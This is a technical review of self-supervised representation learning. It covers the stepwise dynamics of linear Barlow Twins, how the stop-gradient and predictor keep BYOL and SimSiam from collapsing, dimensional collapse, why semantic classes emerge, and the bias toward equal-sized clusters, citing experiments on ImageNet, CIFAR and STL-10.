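Identifiability theorems describe encoders that have already minimised the loss. But a loss can have many minima, and gradient descent reaches only one of them. On the four pictures, a two-dimensional encoder can bring a simplified Barlow Twins loss to zero by keeping the constant pattern and the class, the background and the interaction, or any of infinitely many mixtures. Which of these it learns depends on how training proceeds, whereas the spectral contrastive loss was lowest only for the constant and the class.

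### A linear model of Barlow Twins

To calculate that outcome, Simon, Knutins and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning*, replaced the network with a single matrix, so that $f(x) = Wx$. They also gave every entry of the correlation matrix equal weight in the loss and dropped the step that standardises each coordinate across the batch. For $n$ positive pairs $(x_i, x_i')$ the loss becomes

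$$\mathcal{L} = \|W\Gamma W^{\top} - I\|^2, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_i \left(x_i x_i'^{\top} + x_i' x_i^{\top}\right)$$

The matrix $\Gamma$ is the cross-correlation of the inputs, and it depends only on the data and the augmentations. Each of its eigenvectors is a pattern in the input. The eigenvalue $\gamma_j$ is large if the inputs vary a lot along that pattern and the two views of an input have similar values along it.

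Gradient descent with very small steps changes the weights at the rate

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = -4\,(W\Gamma W^{\top} - I)\,W\Gamma$$

Suppose that at the start each output dimension responds to just one eigenvector, with strength $s_j$. The equation then splits into separate ones, and so does the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_j (1-\gamma_j s_j^2)^2, \qquad \frac{ds_j}{dt} = 4\gamma_j s_j\,(1-\gamma_j s_j^2)$$

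If $\gamma_j$ is positive, $s_j$ grows until $s_j^2 = 1/\gamma_j$, where its term in the loss is zero. If $\gamma_j$ is negative, $s_j$ shrinks to zero. Growth from a small start is slow, because the rate is proportional to $s_j$ itself. While $s_j$ is small the bracket is close to 1, so $s_j^2(t) \approx s_j^2(0)\,e^{8\gamma_j t}$. Setting this equal to the final value $1/\gamma_j$ gives the time at which the model learns the pattern:

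$$t_j = \frac{-\log\left(s_j^2(0)\,\gamma_j\right)}{8\gamma_j}$$

The starting strength enters only through a logarithm, so the eigenvalue largely determines the order.

For the four pictures, let each input be a list of four numbers with a 2 in that picture's place and zeros elsewhere. Then $\Gamma$ equals the matrix $A$ from the augmentation graph, with eigenvalues 1, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. A four-dimensional encoder that starts with every $s_j^2$ at 0.000001 learns the constant pattern at about $t = 1.7$, the class at 1.9, the background at 3.0 and the interaction at 3.6. Each step lowers the loss by 1, from 4 to 0. The constant pattern carries no information about the picture and appears only because the simplified loss leaves out the usual centring.

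Each step is gradual, with $\gamma_j s_j^2$ taking about 0.55 units of time to rise from 10% to 90% of its final level for the constant and 1.1 for the interaction. The constant and the class would therefore look like a single drop on a graph of the loss. Smaller starting weights separate the steps, because they lengthen the wait before each rise but not the rise itself. If $s_j^2$ starts at $10^{-12}$, the times become 3.5, 3.9, 5.9 and 7.1.

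The plateaus come from the shape of the loss. As a function of $s_j$, the term $(1-\gamma_j s_j^2)^2$ has a local maximum at zero and a minimum on either side. The gradient vanishes at zero, so coefficients that start near it grow slowly at first. Simon and colleagues contrast this with supervised training of a comparable linear model, where the squared error is bowl-shaped and slopes at zero, so the coefficients start moving at once.

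### How training selects a minimum

Real training starts from random weights, which mix all the patterns. While the weights are small, $W(t) \approx W(0)\,e^{4\Gamma t}$, so the patterns with the largest eigenvalues soon dominate. A two-dimensional encoder can represent only two patterns. By about $t = 1.9$ it has learned the constant and the class, and the loss is near zero. The gradient therefore vanishes before the encoder learns the background, which would have taken until $t = 3.0$.

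The encoder does keep a trace of the background. If the starting weights are about 0.001, the background's weight reaches roughly a tenth of the class's before training stops. Simon and colleagues argue that such traces disappear as the starting weights approach zero, but their derivation is informal.

They do prove that the solution reached in this limit has the smallest weights of all the zero-loss solutions. For the four pictures the reason is short. Any zero-loss encoder can be written as $W = M\Gamma^{-1/2}$, where the rows of $M$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and its total squared weight is

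$$\|W\|^2 = \mathrm{tr}\left(M\Gamma^{-1}M^{\top}\right)$$

This is smallest when $M$ selects the patterns with the largest $\gamma_j$. Keeping the constant and the class gives $1/1 + 1/0.9 \approx 2.1$, whereas keeping the background and the interaction gives $1/0.6 + 1/0.5 \approx 3.7$. The preference for small weights is therefore an inductive bias here, as it was for the pair of numbers that had to sum to 2.

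This bias depends on how the inputs are scaled. Suppose the inputs vary twice as much along the background pattern, as they might if the background covered most of each photograph. The pattern's eigenvalue rises fourfold to 2.4, and the model learns the background first, at $t = 0.7$. A two-dimensional encoder then keeps the background and the constant and discards the class, even though the pictures, the positive pairs and the set of functions that reach zero loss are unchanged.

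The calculation extends to very wide neural networks. In the limit of infinite width, and with suitable starting weights, a network behaves like a linear model applied to a fixed, very long list of features of the input. Its neural tangent kernel is the inner product of two inputs' feature lists and measures how strongly a training step on one input changes the output for the other. Simon and colleagues rewrote their solution in terms of this kernel. The network learns the leading eigenvectors of a matrix built from the kernel and the positive pairs, and again reaches the solution with the smallest norm.

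This partly answers Saunshi and colleagues' objection to the augmentation graph. When all four eigenvalues of $A$ are equal, the kernel can still rank the patterns. If the architecture makes two dogs more alike than two beaches, the network learns the class before the background.

### Steps in trained networks

A linear model trained on crops of 500 small photographs followed the predicted curves closely. In a harder test, Simon and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, on STL-10 with Barlow Twins, SimCLR and VICReg. They shrank the starting weights to roughly a tenth of their usual size and lowered the learning rate. With all three methods the loss fell in steps, and at each step one more eigenvalue of the output's covariance or correlation matrix rose from near zero. The representation $h$, which the theory does not cover, gained dimensions at the same times.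 These settings slowed training and lowered probe accuracy by a few points.

With ordinary starting weights and learning rates, the steps are blurrier. The eigenvalues still form two bands, one for directions that have grown and one for those that have not, and individual eigenvalues move from the lower band to the upper one as training proceeds. Barlow Twins and VICReg seem to add a few directions at a time. SimCLR's steps remained visible even in its loss curve, which surprised the researchers. They did not immediately see steps with BYOL.

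They also tested whether the theory predicts the features themselves. They trained networks with 50 outputs and measured the overlap between the space of functions spanned by the outputs and the predicted space, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and random spaces score 0.025.

| Compared with the trained outputs | Barlow Twins | SimCLR | VICReg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prediction, from the kernel and the positive pairs | 0.615 | 0.517 | 0.592 |
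| Leading eigenvectors of the kernel alone | 0.510 | 0.450 | 0.481 |

The overlap is far above chance, but the kernel alone accounts for most of it. The calculation also used the kernel of the trained network, so it could not have been made before training. Predictions from the kernel at the start of training were generally worse. The experiments therefore give much stronger support to the claim that these networks add dimensions in sequence than to the account of which features come first.

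The outputs of the three methods also overlap with one another by 0.40 to 0.50, which is some evidence that methods with different formulas learn similar things. A blog post about the work by the company Imbue, *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023), reports that the first few dimensions sometimes represent the hue and saturation of an image's average colour. The post also suggests that self-supervised training is slow because the late dimensions take a long time to grow.

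### Why BYOL and SimSiam do not collapse

Because the collapsed solution minimises the loss of BYOL and SimSiam, the explanation for why training avoids it has to lie in the updates.

A one-dimensional example shows the effect of the stop-gradient. Let both views have the same representation, a single number $z$, and let the predictor multiply it by $p$, so that the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(pz - z)^2$. Without the stop-gradient, the gradient flows through both the prediction and the target, and $z$ moves towards zero at the rate $-(1-p)^2 z$. With the stop-gradient, the update treats the target as fixed, and the rate is $p(1-p)z$. If $z = 1$ and $p = 0.5$, the rates are −0.25 and +0.25. In the second case, the encoder raises $z$ because the prediction is below the target, but the target is another copy of $z$, so it rises too.

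In *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*, Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021) analysed a fuller version in which the predictor also learns and the two views differ. Their encoder and predictor are linear, the data vary equally in all directions, and augmentation adds noise of variance $\sigma^2$. They proved that, under mild conditions, removing either the stop-gradient or the predictor drives the weights to zero.

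With both in place, and a symmetric predictor, the predictor's eigenvectors gradually line up with those of the correlation matrix of the encoder's outputs. Each direction then evolves separately. Let $v$ be the variance of the representation along one direction, $p$ the predictor's multiplier there, $\alpha$ the predictor's learning rate relative to the encoder's, and $\eta$ the weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights. For SimSiam,

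$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \alpha v\,[1-(1+\sigma^2)p] - \eta p, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = 2pv\,[1-(1+\sigma^2)p] - 2\eta v$$

Without weight decay, $v - p^2/\alpha$ stays constant during training. A direction will not collapse if this quantity starts above zero, which is easier to achieve with a larger $\alpha$, meaning a faster predictor. But $v$ grows by only $1/\alpha$ times the increase in $p^2$, so the encoder barely changes if the predictor is too fast.

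Weight decay gradually erases the starting conditions and ties $v$ to $p^2/\alpha$. The multiplier then follows

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p^2\,[1-(1+\sigma^2)p] - \eta p$$

With $\sigma^2 = 0.25$ and $\eta = 0.1$, a multiplier that starts above about 0.12 settles at 0.68, while one that starts lower falls to zero. With the same $\eta$ but $\sigma^2$ above 1.5, the multiplier falls to zero from any start. The collapsed solution, zero, is therefore still stable. The model assumes equal noise in every direction. If the same equation held when noise differed between directions, the encoder would discard the directions that augmentation disturbs most, even though the loss doesn't explicitly specify that criterion.

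Tian and colleagues checked these conclusions with nonlinear encoders. In BYOL, the predictor did align with the correlation matrix. Weight decay raised accuracy on STL-10 from 70.6% to 74.5%. When they forced a linear predictor to be symmetric, BYOL scored 75.1% with its trailing teacher and 36.6% without it. In the theory, the teacher helps by providing a modest target while the encoder is changing quickly, and a predictor that learns faster should have the same effect. In their experiments, a symmetric predictor did begin to work without a teacher when they raised its learning rate.

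They also tried DirectPred, which sets a linear predictor by formula instead of training it by gradient descent. It computes the correlation matrix of the encoder's outputs and gives the predictor the same eigenvectors, with eigenvalues close to the square roots of the matrix's eigenvalues. On ImageNet this scored 72.4%, against 69.9% for a linear predictor trained by gradient descent and 72.5% for BYOL's usual two-layer predictor. The theory therefore describes the linear predictor's role well enough for a formula to replace training it.

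By contrast, replacing the predictor after every batch with an estimate of the lowest-error predictor gave only 40.7% on STL-10, whereas a linear predictor trained normally reaches 74–75%. This result is hard to reconcile with explanations that rely on an accurate predictor, including Mikulasch and Zenke's entropy argument, although the inserted predictor only approximated the best one.

### Implicit variance regularisation

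Halvagal, Laborieux and Zenke (2022), in *Implicit variance regularization in non-contrastive SSL*, showed that a predictor and a stop-gradient can have a similar effect to VICReg's variance penalty, although the loss has no such term. They set the predictor by a formula like DirectPred's, so that its multiplier $\lambda_m$ in each direction is a power of the representation's variance there. If the loss is the squared distance, the representation follows

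$$\frac{dz_m}{dt} = \eta\,\lambda_m(1-\lambda_m)\,z_m$$

where $\eta$ is now the learning rate. Directions with $\lambda_m$ below 1 grow and those above 1 shrink, so every variance approaches 1.

BYOL and SimSiam use the cosine loss, which ignores the length of the vectors, so no particular variance can be the target. Halvagal and colleagues found that the directions then affect one another. Once the multipliers are comparable in size, the growth rate of direction $m$ has the sign of

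$$\sum_{k\neq m}\lambda_k(\lambda_k-\lambda_m)$$

With two directions, the larger shrinks and the smaller grows until they are equal. The common value depends on the run.

In both cases the growth rate contains a factor $\lambda_m$, so weak directions learn slowly. To test this, Halvagal and colleagues designed losses, called IsoLoss, that remove the factor. The squared-distance version has the same value as the original loss for any weights and differs only in where the stop-gradient is placed. With a ResNet-18, a smaller image network, IsoLoss sped up early learning as predicted. Its cosine version also worked without the trailing teacher. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, DirectPred's accuracy fell to 12.1% without a teacher, while IsoLoss reached 91.5%, close to BYOL's 92.6% with one.

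This is better evidence than the absence of collapse, because Halvagal and colleagues used the equations to decide what to change and then observed most of the predicted effects. The predictions fit standard BYOL less completely. With its usual nonlinear predictor and the cosine loss, the variances behaved much as predicted and grew one by one, although Simon and colleagues saw no such steps in their own BYOL runs. With the squared-distance loss, the variances spread over a wide range and did not settle near 1.

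More recent work tries to use the stop-gradient to choose what the encoder separates. *Implicit Contrastive Representation Learning with Guided Stop-gradient* (2025) takes two views of each of two photographs and measures the four distances between views of different photographs. It applies the predictor to the closest two views and the stop-gradient to the others. This is meant to push the photographs apart, even though the loss has no term for doing so.

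### Dimensional collapse

VICReg's covariance penalty guards against dimensional collapse, a subtler kind of collapse in which representations fill only some of their dimensions. *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (Jing, Vincent and colleagues, 2021) found it in SimCLR, even though SimCLR's loss pushes the representations of different photographs apart. After 100 passes through ImageNet, the 128-number output $z$ had almost no variance in some directions.

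They traced one cause to strong augmentation. For a single linear layer trained with InfoNCE, the weights follow

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = WX, \qquad X = \hat\Sigma_0 - \hat\Sigma_1$$

where $\hat\Sigma_0$ measures how much different images differ from one another and $\hat\Sigma_1$ how much the views of one image differ, both weighted by how the loss currently compares them. If augmentation changes a direction more than the images themselves do, $X$ is negative there and the weights decay exponentially. The proof holds $X$ fixed, although it changes during training. The prediction fits SimCLR's loss of rotation information in $z$.

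Depth can cause dimensional collapse even when augmentation is weak. In a linear network with two layers, the layers line up, and a direction's strength in one layer, $\sigma_1$, grows at the rate $\sigma_1\sigma_2^2\,x$, where $\sigma_2$ is its strength in the other layer and $x$ is the positive value of $X$ along that direction. If the two strengths are equal, the rate is proportional to their cube, so a direction that starts twice as strong grows eight times as fast. Jing and colleagues describe the result as a preference for low-rank solutions. The weak directions in this model lag behind but never shrink, however, so the amount of collapse observed may depend on when training ends. Simon and colleagues also found many eigenvalues still small late in ordinary training, but in their model the delay comes from the loss and requires only one layer.

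The projection head protects the encoder from much of this collapse. When Jing and colleagues trained SimCLR without a head, $h$ collapsed along many dimensions, and the linear probe scored 51.5% on ImageNet. A linear head raised this to 61.1% and a two-layer nonlinear head to 66.5%. Their theory implies that if the encoder's last layer can align with the head, a linear head needs only to rescale coordinates and drop some of them. They therefore removed the head and applied the loss to a fixed part of $h$, and the linear probe scored 62.7%. The rest of $h$ remained useful because skip connections carry information into it from earlier layers. They acknowledge that their theory does not fully explain why a nonlinear head works better.

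Balestriero and colleagues report that $z$ collapses to different degrees in different methods, while $h$ does not collapse in this way. They also cite several studies that link dimensional collapse to performance on later tasks. In some of these studies, collapse predicted performance well without labels.

In simpler models, the collapse can be complete. Esser, Mukherjee and Ghoshdastidar (2023), in *Representation Learning Dynamics of Self-Supervised Models*, studied one loss that only rewards a large inner product between partners, and another that also penalizes the inner product with one unrelated input. In a linear or kernel model, every output coordinate follows the same equation. The coordinates all end up carrying the same feature because there are no labels to pull them in different directions, as there are in supervised training. Limiting the total size of the weights does not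 help, because the best solution can still leave all but one coordinate at zero.

Requiring the weight matrices to have perpendicular rows or columns of length 1 does prevent this collapse. Training then amounts to gradient descent on a Grassmannian, the space whose points are all the subspaces of a given dimension. Moving from one point to another changes which features the encoder keeps, whereas rotating the encoder's coordinates changes nothing. Let $\Lambda$ contain the eigenvalues of the data matrix $C$ that defines the loss, and let $q$ contain the encoder's outputs for the corresponding eigenvectors. The outputs follow

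$$\frac{dq}{dt} = -2\left[2\Lambda q - \Lambda qq^{\top}q - qq^{\top}\Lambda q\right]$$

For a one-dimensional encoder, Esser and colleagues showed that $q$ converges to the eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue, or shrinks to zero if all the eigenvalues are positive. For the four pictures, the contrastive version of the loss gives eigenvalues per training example of 0 for the constant, −0.9 for the class, −0.6 for the background and −0.5 for the interaction, so the encoder learns the class. Subtracting the unrelated input removes the constant, and the remaining patterns have the same ranking as in the linear Barlow Twins.

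Esser and colleagues argue that the same total collapse should occur with InfoNCE in a linear model. Trained SimCLR networks lose some dimensions but keep many, so the simplified loss, the simplified network or both must leave out something that prevents total collapse in practice.

### What linear and infinitely wide models leave out

In a linear or infinitely wide model, the features from which the encoder builds its output are fixed before training. A real network's hidden layers change as it learns, and its kernel changes with them, which may be why the kernel at the start of training predicted the ResNets' outputs poorly. The theory can explain why a network starts using an available "dog" feature before a "beach" feature, but not how its hidden layers come to have a "dog" feature.

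Esser and colleagues argue that the gap can be small. They prove that a two-layer nonlinear network with their constraints is close to a linear one at the start of training if its hidden layer is wide enough, and they conjecture that it stays close. In their simulations, the difference shrank with width for the tanh activation function and, more slowly, for the common ReLU, but it grew for the sigmoid, which does not meet their conditions. Their test on real images used only two classes of handwritten digits, with 200 examples each.

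Simon and colleagues, by contrast, suspect that the steps do not depend on linearity. Every new dimension has to leave a flat point where its strength is zero, and such a point can exist in a network whose kernel changes. They therefore conjecture that stepwise learning is generic for suitable losses, and they suspect that the hidden layers of masked autoencoders may also gain dimensions in steps if their starting weights are small.

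## Why do semantic classes appear without labels?

Encoders trained with joint-embedding losses place photographs of different dogs near each other. It is not obvious why these losses would lead a network to develop a feature for dogs, and a contrastive loss even pushes such photographs apart. Ben-Shaul and colleagues measured how strong this grouping is and when it develops during training.

### Two measures of clustering

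Let $\mu_c$ be the centre of class $c$, meaning the average representation of its images. The nearest-class-centre (NCC) classifier assigns an input to the class with the closest centre:

$$h(x) = \arg\min_c \|f(x)-\mu_c\|$$

Nearest class-centre (NCC) classification is one kind of linear classifier, so the best linear classifier is always at least as accurate. The two differ most when classes form long, thin clouds side by side, which a line can separate but distance to a centre cannot. NCC accuracy close to that of a linear probe therefore suggests compact clusters.

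The second measure is the class-distance normalised variance (CDNV). For classes $i$ and $j$ it is

$$V_{ij} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_i+\mathrm{Var}_j}{2\,\|\mu_i-\mu_j\|^2}$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_i$ is the mean squared distance of the class's representations from their centre. Two classes with variance 2 and centres 4 apart have a CDNV of 0.125. A value of zero means that all images in a class have the same representation, which would erase any other grouping, such as by background. High NCC accuracy is less demanding, and an encoder can have it for several groupings at once.

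### The experiments on CIFAR-100

Ben-Shaul and colleagues trained a convolutional network with VICReg for 1,000 passes through CIFAR-100. The dataset's 100 classes form 20 superclasses, such as "fish", which contains aquarium fish, flatfish, rays, sharks and trout. They used neither the class labels nor the superclass labels to train the network.

One experiment tested grouping by photograph using 500 training images, each treated as its own class. Each image had 100 augmented versions, plus 20 more kept for testing. NCC accuracy on the training data was near 1.0 for the 500 photographs and about 0.41 for the 100 real classes, where guessing would give 0.01.

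Grouping by photograph improved mostly early in training and then levelled off, while grouping by class improved throughout. By epoch 100, NCC accuracy for photographs was at least 0.9 times linear-probe accuracy. For classes, this ratio rose more slowly, to about 0.75. Linear-probe accuracy on the superclasses also rose substantially.

A network trained with labels reached an NCC accuracy of 1.0 on its training images but scored slightly lower than VICReg on new ones. Adding augmentation to the supervised training raised its test accuracy considerably, so some of VICReg's success may come from the augmentations rather than its objective.

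A probe can read many groupings from a large representation, so its accuracy on the real classes needs a baseline. Ben-Shaul and colleagues trained a separate network with labels and saved its predictions at several stages. These predictions were arbitrary before training, though consistent for each image, and close to the true classes by the end. As VICReg training proceeded, probes became much better at recovering the late predictions but hardly improved on the most arbitrary ones. Compared with the arbitrary groups, the real classes moved further apart but did not become tighter.

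This shows that VICReg does not simply make every grouping easier to read. But the comparison did not include groupings by pose or background, so it cannot show whether object classes are special among meaningful groupings. Probes on the convolutional encoder also predicted targets from a vision transformer less well than targets from a convolutional network, at every stage except the last. Some of the apparent bias toward meaningful groupings may therefore be a bias toward functions that convolutional networks compute easily.

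The team also estimated that the mutual information between the input and the representation fell during training. This is weak evidence that the encoder discards information, because Tschannen and colleagues had shown that such estimates can change while the true value stays fixed.

Probe accuracy improved with depth, though accuracy on the 100 classes peaked before the last layers. Accuracy on the superclasses gained relatively more in the deeper layers. In *Clustering Properties of Self-Supervised Learning*, Weng, An and colleagues (2025) trained networks on CIFAR-100 with SimCLR, VICReg and SwAV, which predicts one view's cluster from the other view. Clustering by class kept improving in the encoder's output $h$, but late in training it deteriorated markedly in the projection head's output $z$. Since the loss applies to $z$, this is hard to reconcile with the claim that these losses in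 effect optimise class clustering, and the clusters in $h$ look more like a by-product.

### Does the regulariser cause the clustering?

Ben-Shaul and colleagues plotted each part of VICReg's loss separately during training. The distance term hardly improved, while the variance and covariance penalties fell and probe accuracy on the classes rose. They concluded that the regulariser, which consists of these two penalties, plays a key role in grouping images by class.

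The curves alone do not establish this. A flat distance term may still be necessary, because spreading the representations out tends to separate the two members of a positive pair, and the distance term counteracts that. An account like the linear model of Barlow Twins, in which the inputs and positive pairs determine which features are learned first, would also predict falling penalties and rising class accuracy.

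In a more direct test, reported in an appendix, the researchers changed the weight of the variance penalty. Lowering it from 25 to 5 reduced probe accuracy considerably. Raising it to 100 left accuracy about the same, even though partners were much further apart. So the penalty matters, but a stronger one does not produce better classes, and the weak setting may have failed only because the representation partly collapsed.

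None of these runs removed the distance term. Assran, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning*, note, citing earlier work, that when the penalties dominate, a deep network can satisfy them without keeping any information about its input. The variance and covariance penalties contain no information about which photographs belong together, so although the regulariser may be necessary for VICReg to learn classes, it cannot be sufficient. Ben-Shaul and colleagues acknowledge that it remains unclear how the regulariser produces semantic clusters.

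### Comparison with supervised training

A contrastive loss treats other photographs of the same class as wrong matches, but such photographs are rare when there are many classes. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Luthra, Yang and Galanti, 2025) formalizes this observation in a theorem. It compares a close variant of SimCLR's loss with a supervised version that leaves same-class photographs out of the denominator.

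Cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, so without a temperature the largest term in the denominator is at most $e^2$ times the smallest. With $C$ classes of equal size, the same-class terms therefore add up to at most $e^2/(C-1)$ times the rest, and

$$0 \le \mathcal{L}_{\text{unsupervised}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{supervised}} \le \log\left(1+\frac{e^2}{C-1}\right)$$

The limit is 0.60 for 10 classes and 0.07 for 100. With a temperature $\tau$, the factor becomes $e^{2/\tau}$, so at $\tau = 0.5$ the limit for 100 classes is 0.44.

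The same inequality holds if someone assigns the photographs to 100 equal groups at random, so it cannot explain why the encoder groups dogs together. Luthra and colleagues also acknowledge that close loss values do not guarantee similar representations. On CIFAR-100, with 100 labelled examples per class, NCC accuracy was 57.3% after unsupervised training and 70.8% after training with the supervised version of the loss.

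Grigg and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10, some with SimCLR and some with labels, and compared their layers using centred kernel alignment, which measures how well the pairwise similarities between images in one layer match those in another. The two kinds of network had similar accumulated representations through the intermediate layers, but these diverged rapidly in the last few.

In the SimCLR network, the match between the representations and the class labels rose steadily through the encoder, then fell after the first layer of the head. In the supervised network, the representations of two views of a photograph became less alike with depth, apart from a small recovery near the end, even though its augmentations were milder. Learning to ignore SimCLR's augmentations therefore also produced class structure, but learning the classes did not make the supervised network insensitive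 to augmentation. This evidence comes from one small dataset and one self-supervised method. It shows that the intermediate layers come to resemble the labels, but not that training optimises a supervised objective.

Classes can also be easy to separate without forming tight clusters. Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, measured variance only along the line between two class centres:

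$$\tilde V_{ij} = \frac{u_{ij}^{\top}\Sigma_i u_{ij}}{\|\mu_i-\mu_j\|^2}$$

Here $\Sigma_i$ is the covariance matrix of class $i$ and $u_{ij}$ is the direction from one centre to the other. If the centres are known exactly, NCC misclassifies an image of class $i$ as class $j$ only when the image, measured along $u_{ij}$, lies at least half the distance between the centres from its own class centre. By Chebyshev's inequality, this happens with probability at most $4\tilde V_{ij}$, however much the class varies in other directions.

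The directional form of class-distance-normalised variance (CDNV) fell from roughly 0.5–2 to 0.03–0.13 in SimCLR, VICReg, a successor to DINO and a masked autoencoder, all trained on a subset of ImageNet, while ordinary CDNV fell only modestly. The masked autoencoder's loss has neither positive pairs nor a penalty on batch statistics, so a regulariser like VICReg's cannot explain how its classes become organised.

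Another experiment used generated images whose colour, background, shape and size varied independently. During training, the directions in the encoder's representation space that separated values of one property became nearly perpendicular to those for the other properties. An encoder can thus organise its inputs by several properties at once, and evaluating it with a dataset's labels tests only one of these groupings.

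### Human choices in the data and augmentations

People may have put the classes into the data before training began. Lao (2026), in *Position*, argues that unlabelled images still carry human supervision. ImageNet's makers organised it around the noun categories of WordNet, a dictionary database. Photographers usually put their subject in the centre, so two random crops of a dog photograph often show the same dog, whereas two crops of a busy street might show a cyclist and a shop window.

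Even images that nobody curated for training have such regularities. In Lao's example, a web search for "tiger" returns mostly centred animals in standard poses, and a search for "cup" returns many cups with their handles on the right.

The choice of augmentations also reflects human judgement. A flipped photograph of a dog still shows a dog, but flipping a road sign can reverse its meaning. Labels can also influence the choice directly. Chen and colleagues compared strengths of colour distortion by how well a probe then predicted ImageNet's classes.

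Weng and colleagues found some experimental evidence that augmentations affect clustering. They designed a method that uses the encoder's own clusters as training targets, then removed individual augmentations from the view used to form those clusters. Each removal improved clustering by class. However, better clusters do not always mean a better encoder. Replacing random crops with a fixed central crop improved clustering the most but made the representation substantially less useful.

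Lao cites models in the DINO family as evidence for the effect of curation. Their accuracy on ImageNet improved as researchers added object-centred training images, but dropped when the extra data were more generic. This fits his argument, but the test images are also object-centred, so part of the drop could come from a mismatch between training and test data.

Lao also counted papers at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference. The share with "unsupervised" in the title fell from nearly 4% in 2021 to about 1% in 2025. A language model's analysis of the full text of 17,435 papers showed a similar decline. The share of unsupervised and self-supervised work rose from 10.13% in 2015 to 22.17% in 2021, then fell to 12.85% in 2025. Lao's team checked by hand the 287 papers from 2020 to 2025 with "unsupervised" in the title and found that a growing proportion relied on a pretrained model.

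If a new method starts from DINO and then finds objects without labels, much of its success may come from the photographs DINO was trained on. The counts show how common this problem could be, but they don't measure how much human choices contribute to any particular result. Lao also accepts that some useful structure, such as geometry and the way an object's parts move together, does not come from human preferences.

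### The preference for equal-sized clusters

Assran and colleagues identified a more specific assumption, which they call a uniform cluster prior: many joint-embedding methods favour features that divide the data into groups of roughly equal size. It is easiest to see in Masked Siamese Networks (MSN), which give each view a set of probabilities $p$ over $K$ learned clusters. The loss is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_n H(p_n^+,p_n) - \lambda H(\bar p)$$

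The first term is a cross-entropy that makes partners agree. In the second, $\bar p$ is the average of the probabilities over the batch, and its entropy $H(\bar p)$ is highest when every cluster receives an equal share. With two clusters, an even split has an entropy of 1 bit, while a nine-to-one split has 0.47 bits.

Assran and colleagues also relate VICReg to K-means, an older clustering algorithm that works best when clusters have similar sizes. Its objective, the squared distance from each point to its cluster's centre, equals a sum over pairs within the cluster:

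$$\sum_{x\in X_k}\|x-\mu_k\|^2 = \frac{1}{2|X_k|}\sum_{x,x'\in X_k}\|x-x'\|^2$$

VICReg's distance term has the same form, but its pairs are views of the same photograph, so the resemblance alone does not show that different photographs will form equal-sized groups. Kittler, Atito and Awais (2026), in *Information theoretic underpinning of self-supervised learning by clustering*, derive a related correction for self-distillation. They constrain the teacher's outputs, which leads to weighting each cluster by the inverse of its frequency. This weighting simplifies to subtracting a batch mean, much as DINO does.

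Assran and colleagues tested this preference by changing only how they assembled batches from ImageNet. Normal batches drew on 960 classes. The altered batches contained eight classes for SimCLR and two for MSN and VICReg, but every photograph was still equally likely to appear over training as a whole. The table shows how much performance changed, in percentage points. MAE is a masked autoencoder, and data2vec is a latent-prediction method that does not use batch statistics.

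| Method | ImageNet classes | iNaturalist species | Counting objects | Judging distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | −11.2 | −8.0 | −4.3 | +0.9 |
| MSN | −17.7 | −15.1 | −6.4 | +1.9 |
| VICReg | −17.7 | −17.3 | −3.0 | +0.7 |
| data2vec | −0.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | −1.5 |
| MAE | −0.1 | +1.4 | −0.8 | 0.0 |

This is stronger causal evidence than VICReg's loss curves, because the photographs, augmentations and loss formulas stayed the same. If a batch contains only two classes, class provides only one yes-or-no distinction, so the network must use other properties to spread the images out. Visualisations of MSN's clusters fit this explanation. They tended to show specific classes after normal training, but shape, pose or texture after training on the altered batches. For SimCLR, the 2025 theorem by Luthra and colleagues is consistent with this, because with eight classes about one in eight wrong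 candidates belongs to the same class as the correct one.

The regulariser can therefore help produce classes, but only when the classes divide the batch fairly evenly. The results for data2vec and MAE show that the preference for equal-sized clusters is not a general explanation of why classes appear.

Classes in natural data are rarely balanced. The iNaturalist 2018 dataset contains about 430,000 photographs of 8,142 species, some far more common than others. Assran and colleagues trained MSN on it with different target distributions for the clusters. A probe identified species with 29.1% accuracy when the target was uniform, 30.1% when it followed a power law with a few large clusters and many small ones, and 32.1% when it matched the true species frequencies.

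With ImageNet, whose classes are roughly equal in size, the power law lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 81.7% to 63.8%, though it raised accuracy at judging distance from 57.8% to 65.8%. A target that suits one dataset can therefore be wrong for another, and the best one for iNaturalist required counting the species labels.

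## Which features do augmentations and reconstruction favour or suppress?

When Assran and colleagues filled batches with photographs from only two classes, MSN clustered the photographs by shape, pose or texture instead of class. A network seems to learn some features at the expense of others, depending on which ones distinguish the photographs in a batch. Researchers can study this directly by adding a feature to the images, adjusting its strength and measuring which other features the network stops learning.

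### Planted features

In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen, Luo and Li (2020) gave each ImageNet photograph one handwritten digit, copied it to nine fixed places in the photograph, and then applied SimCLR's usual augmentations. They also varied the number of distinct digit images, because a digit drawn from a larger set identifies its photograph better. As this number grew, linear probes on SimCLR's representation got better at recognising digits and much worse at recognising objects. A network trained with ImageNet's labels on the same pictures was hardly affected, so the objects were still recognisable.

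In a second experiment, each image contained two digits on a blank canvas 112 pixels wide. One digit was always 20 pixels wide, and the other ranged from 20 to 80. The table gives a linear probe's accuracy (%) on the 20-pixel digit.

| Network | Other digit 20 wide | 50 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with labels | 99.1 | 99.2 | 99.1 | 99.0 |
| SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | 97.8 | 96.5 | 88.5 | 39.9 |
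| SimCLR, temperature 0.2 | 98.7 | 87.5 | 24.9 | 20.3 |
| Untrained | 16.5 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.5 |

At the higher temperature, SimCLR was barely more accurate than an untrained network on the small digit, while its accuracy on the large one stayed near 99%. SimCLR still scored about 99% after training on canvases with eight digits of equal size, so the number of objects does not explain its poor accuracy on the small digit.
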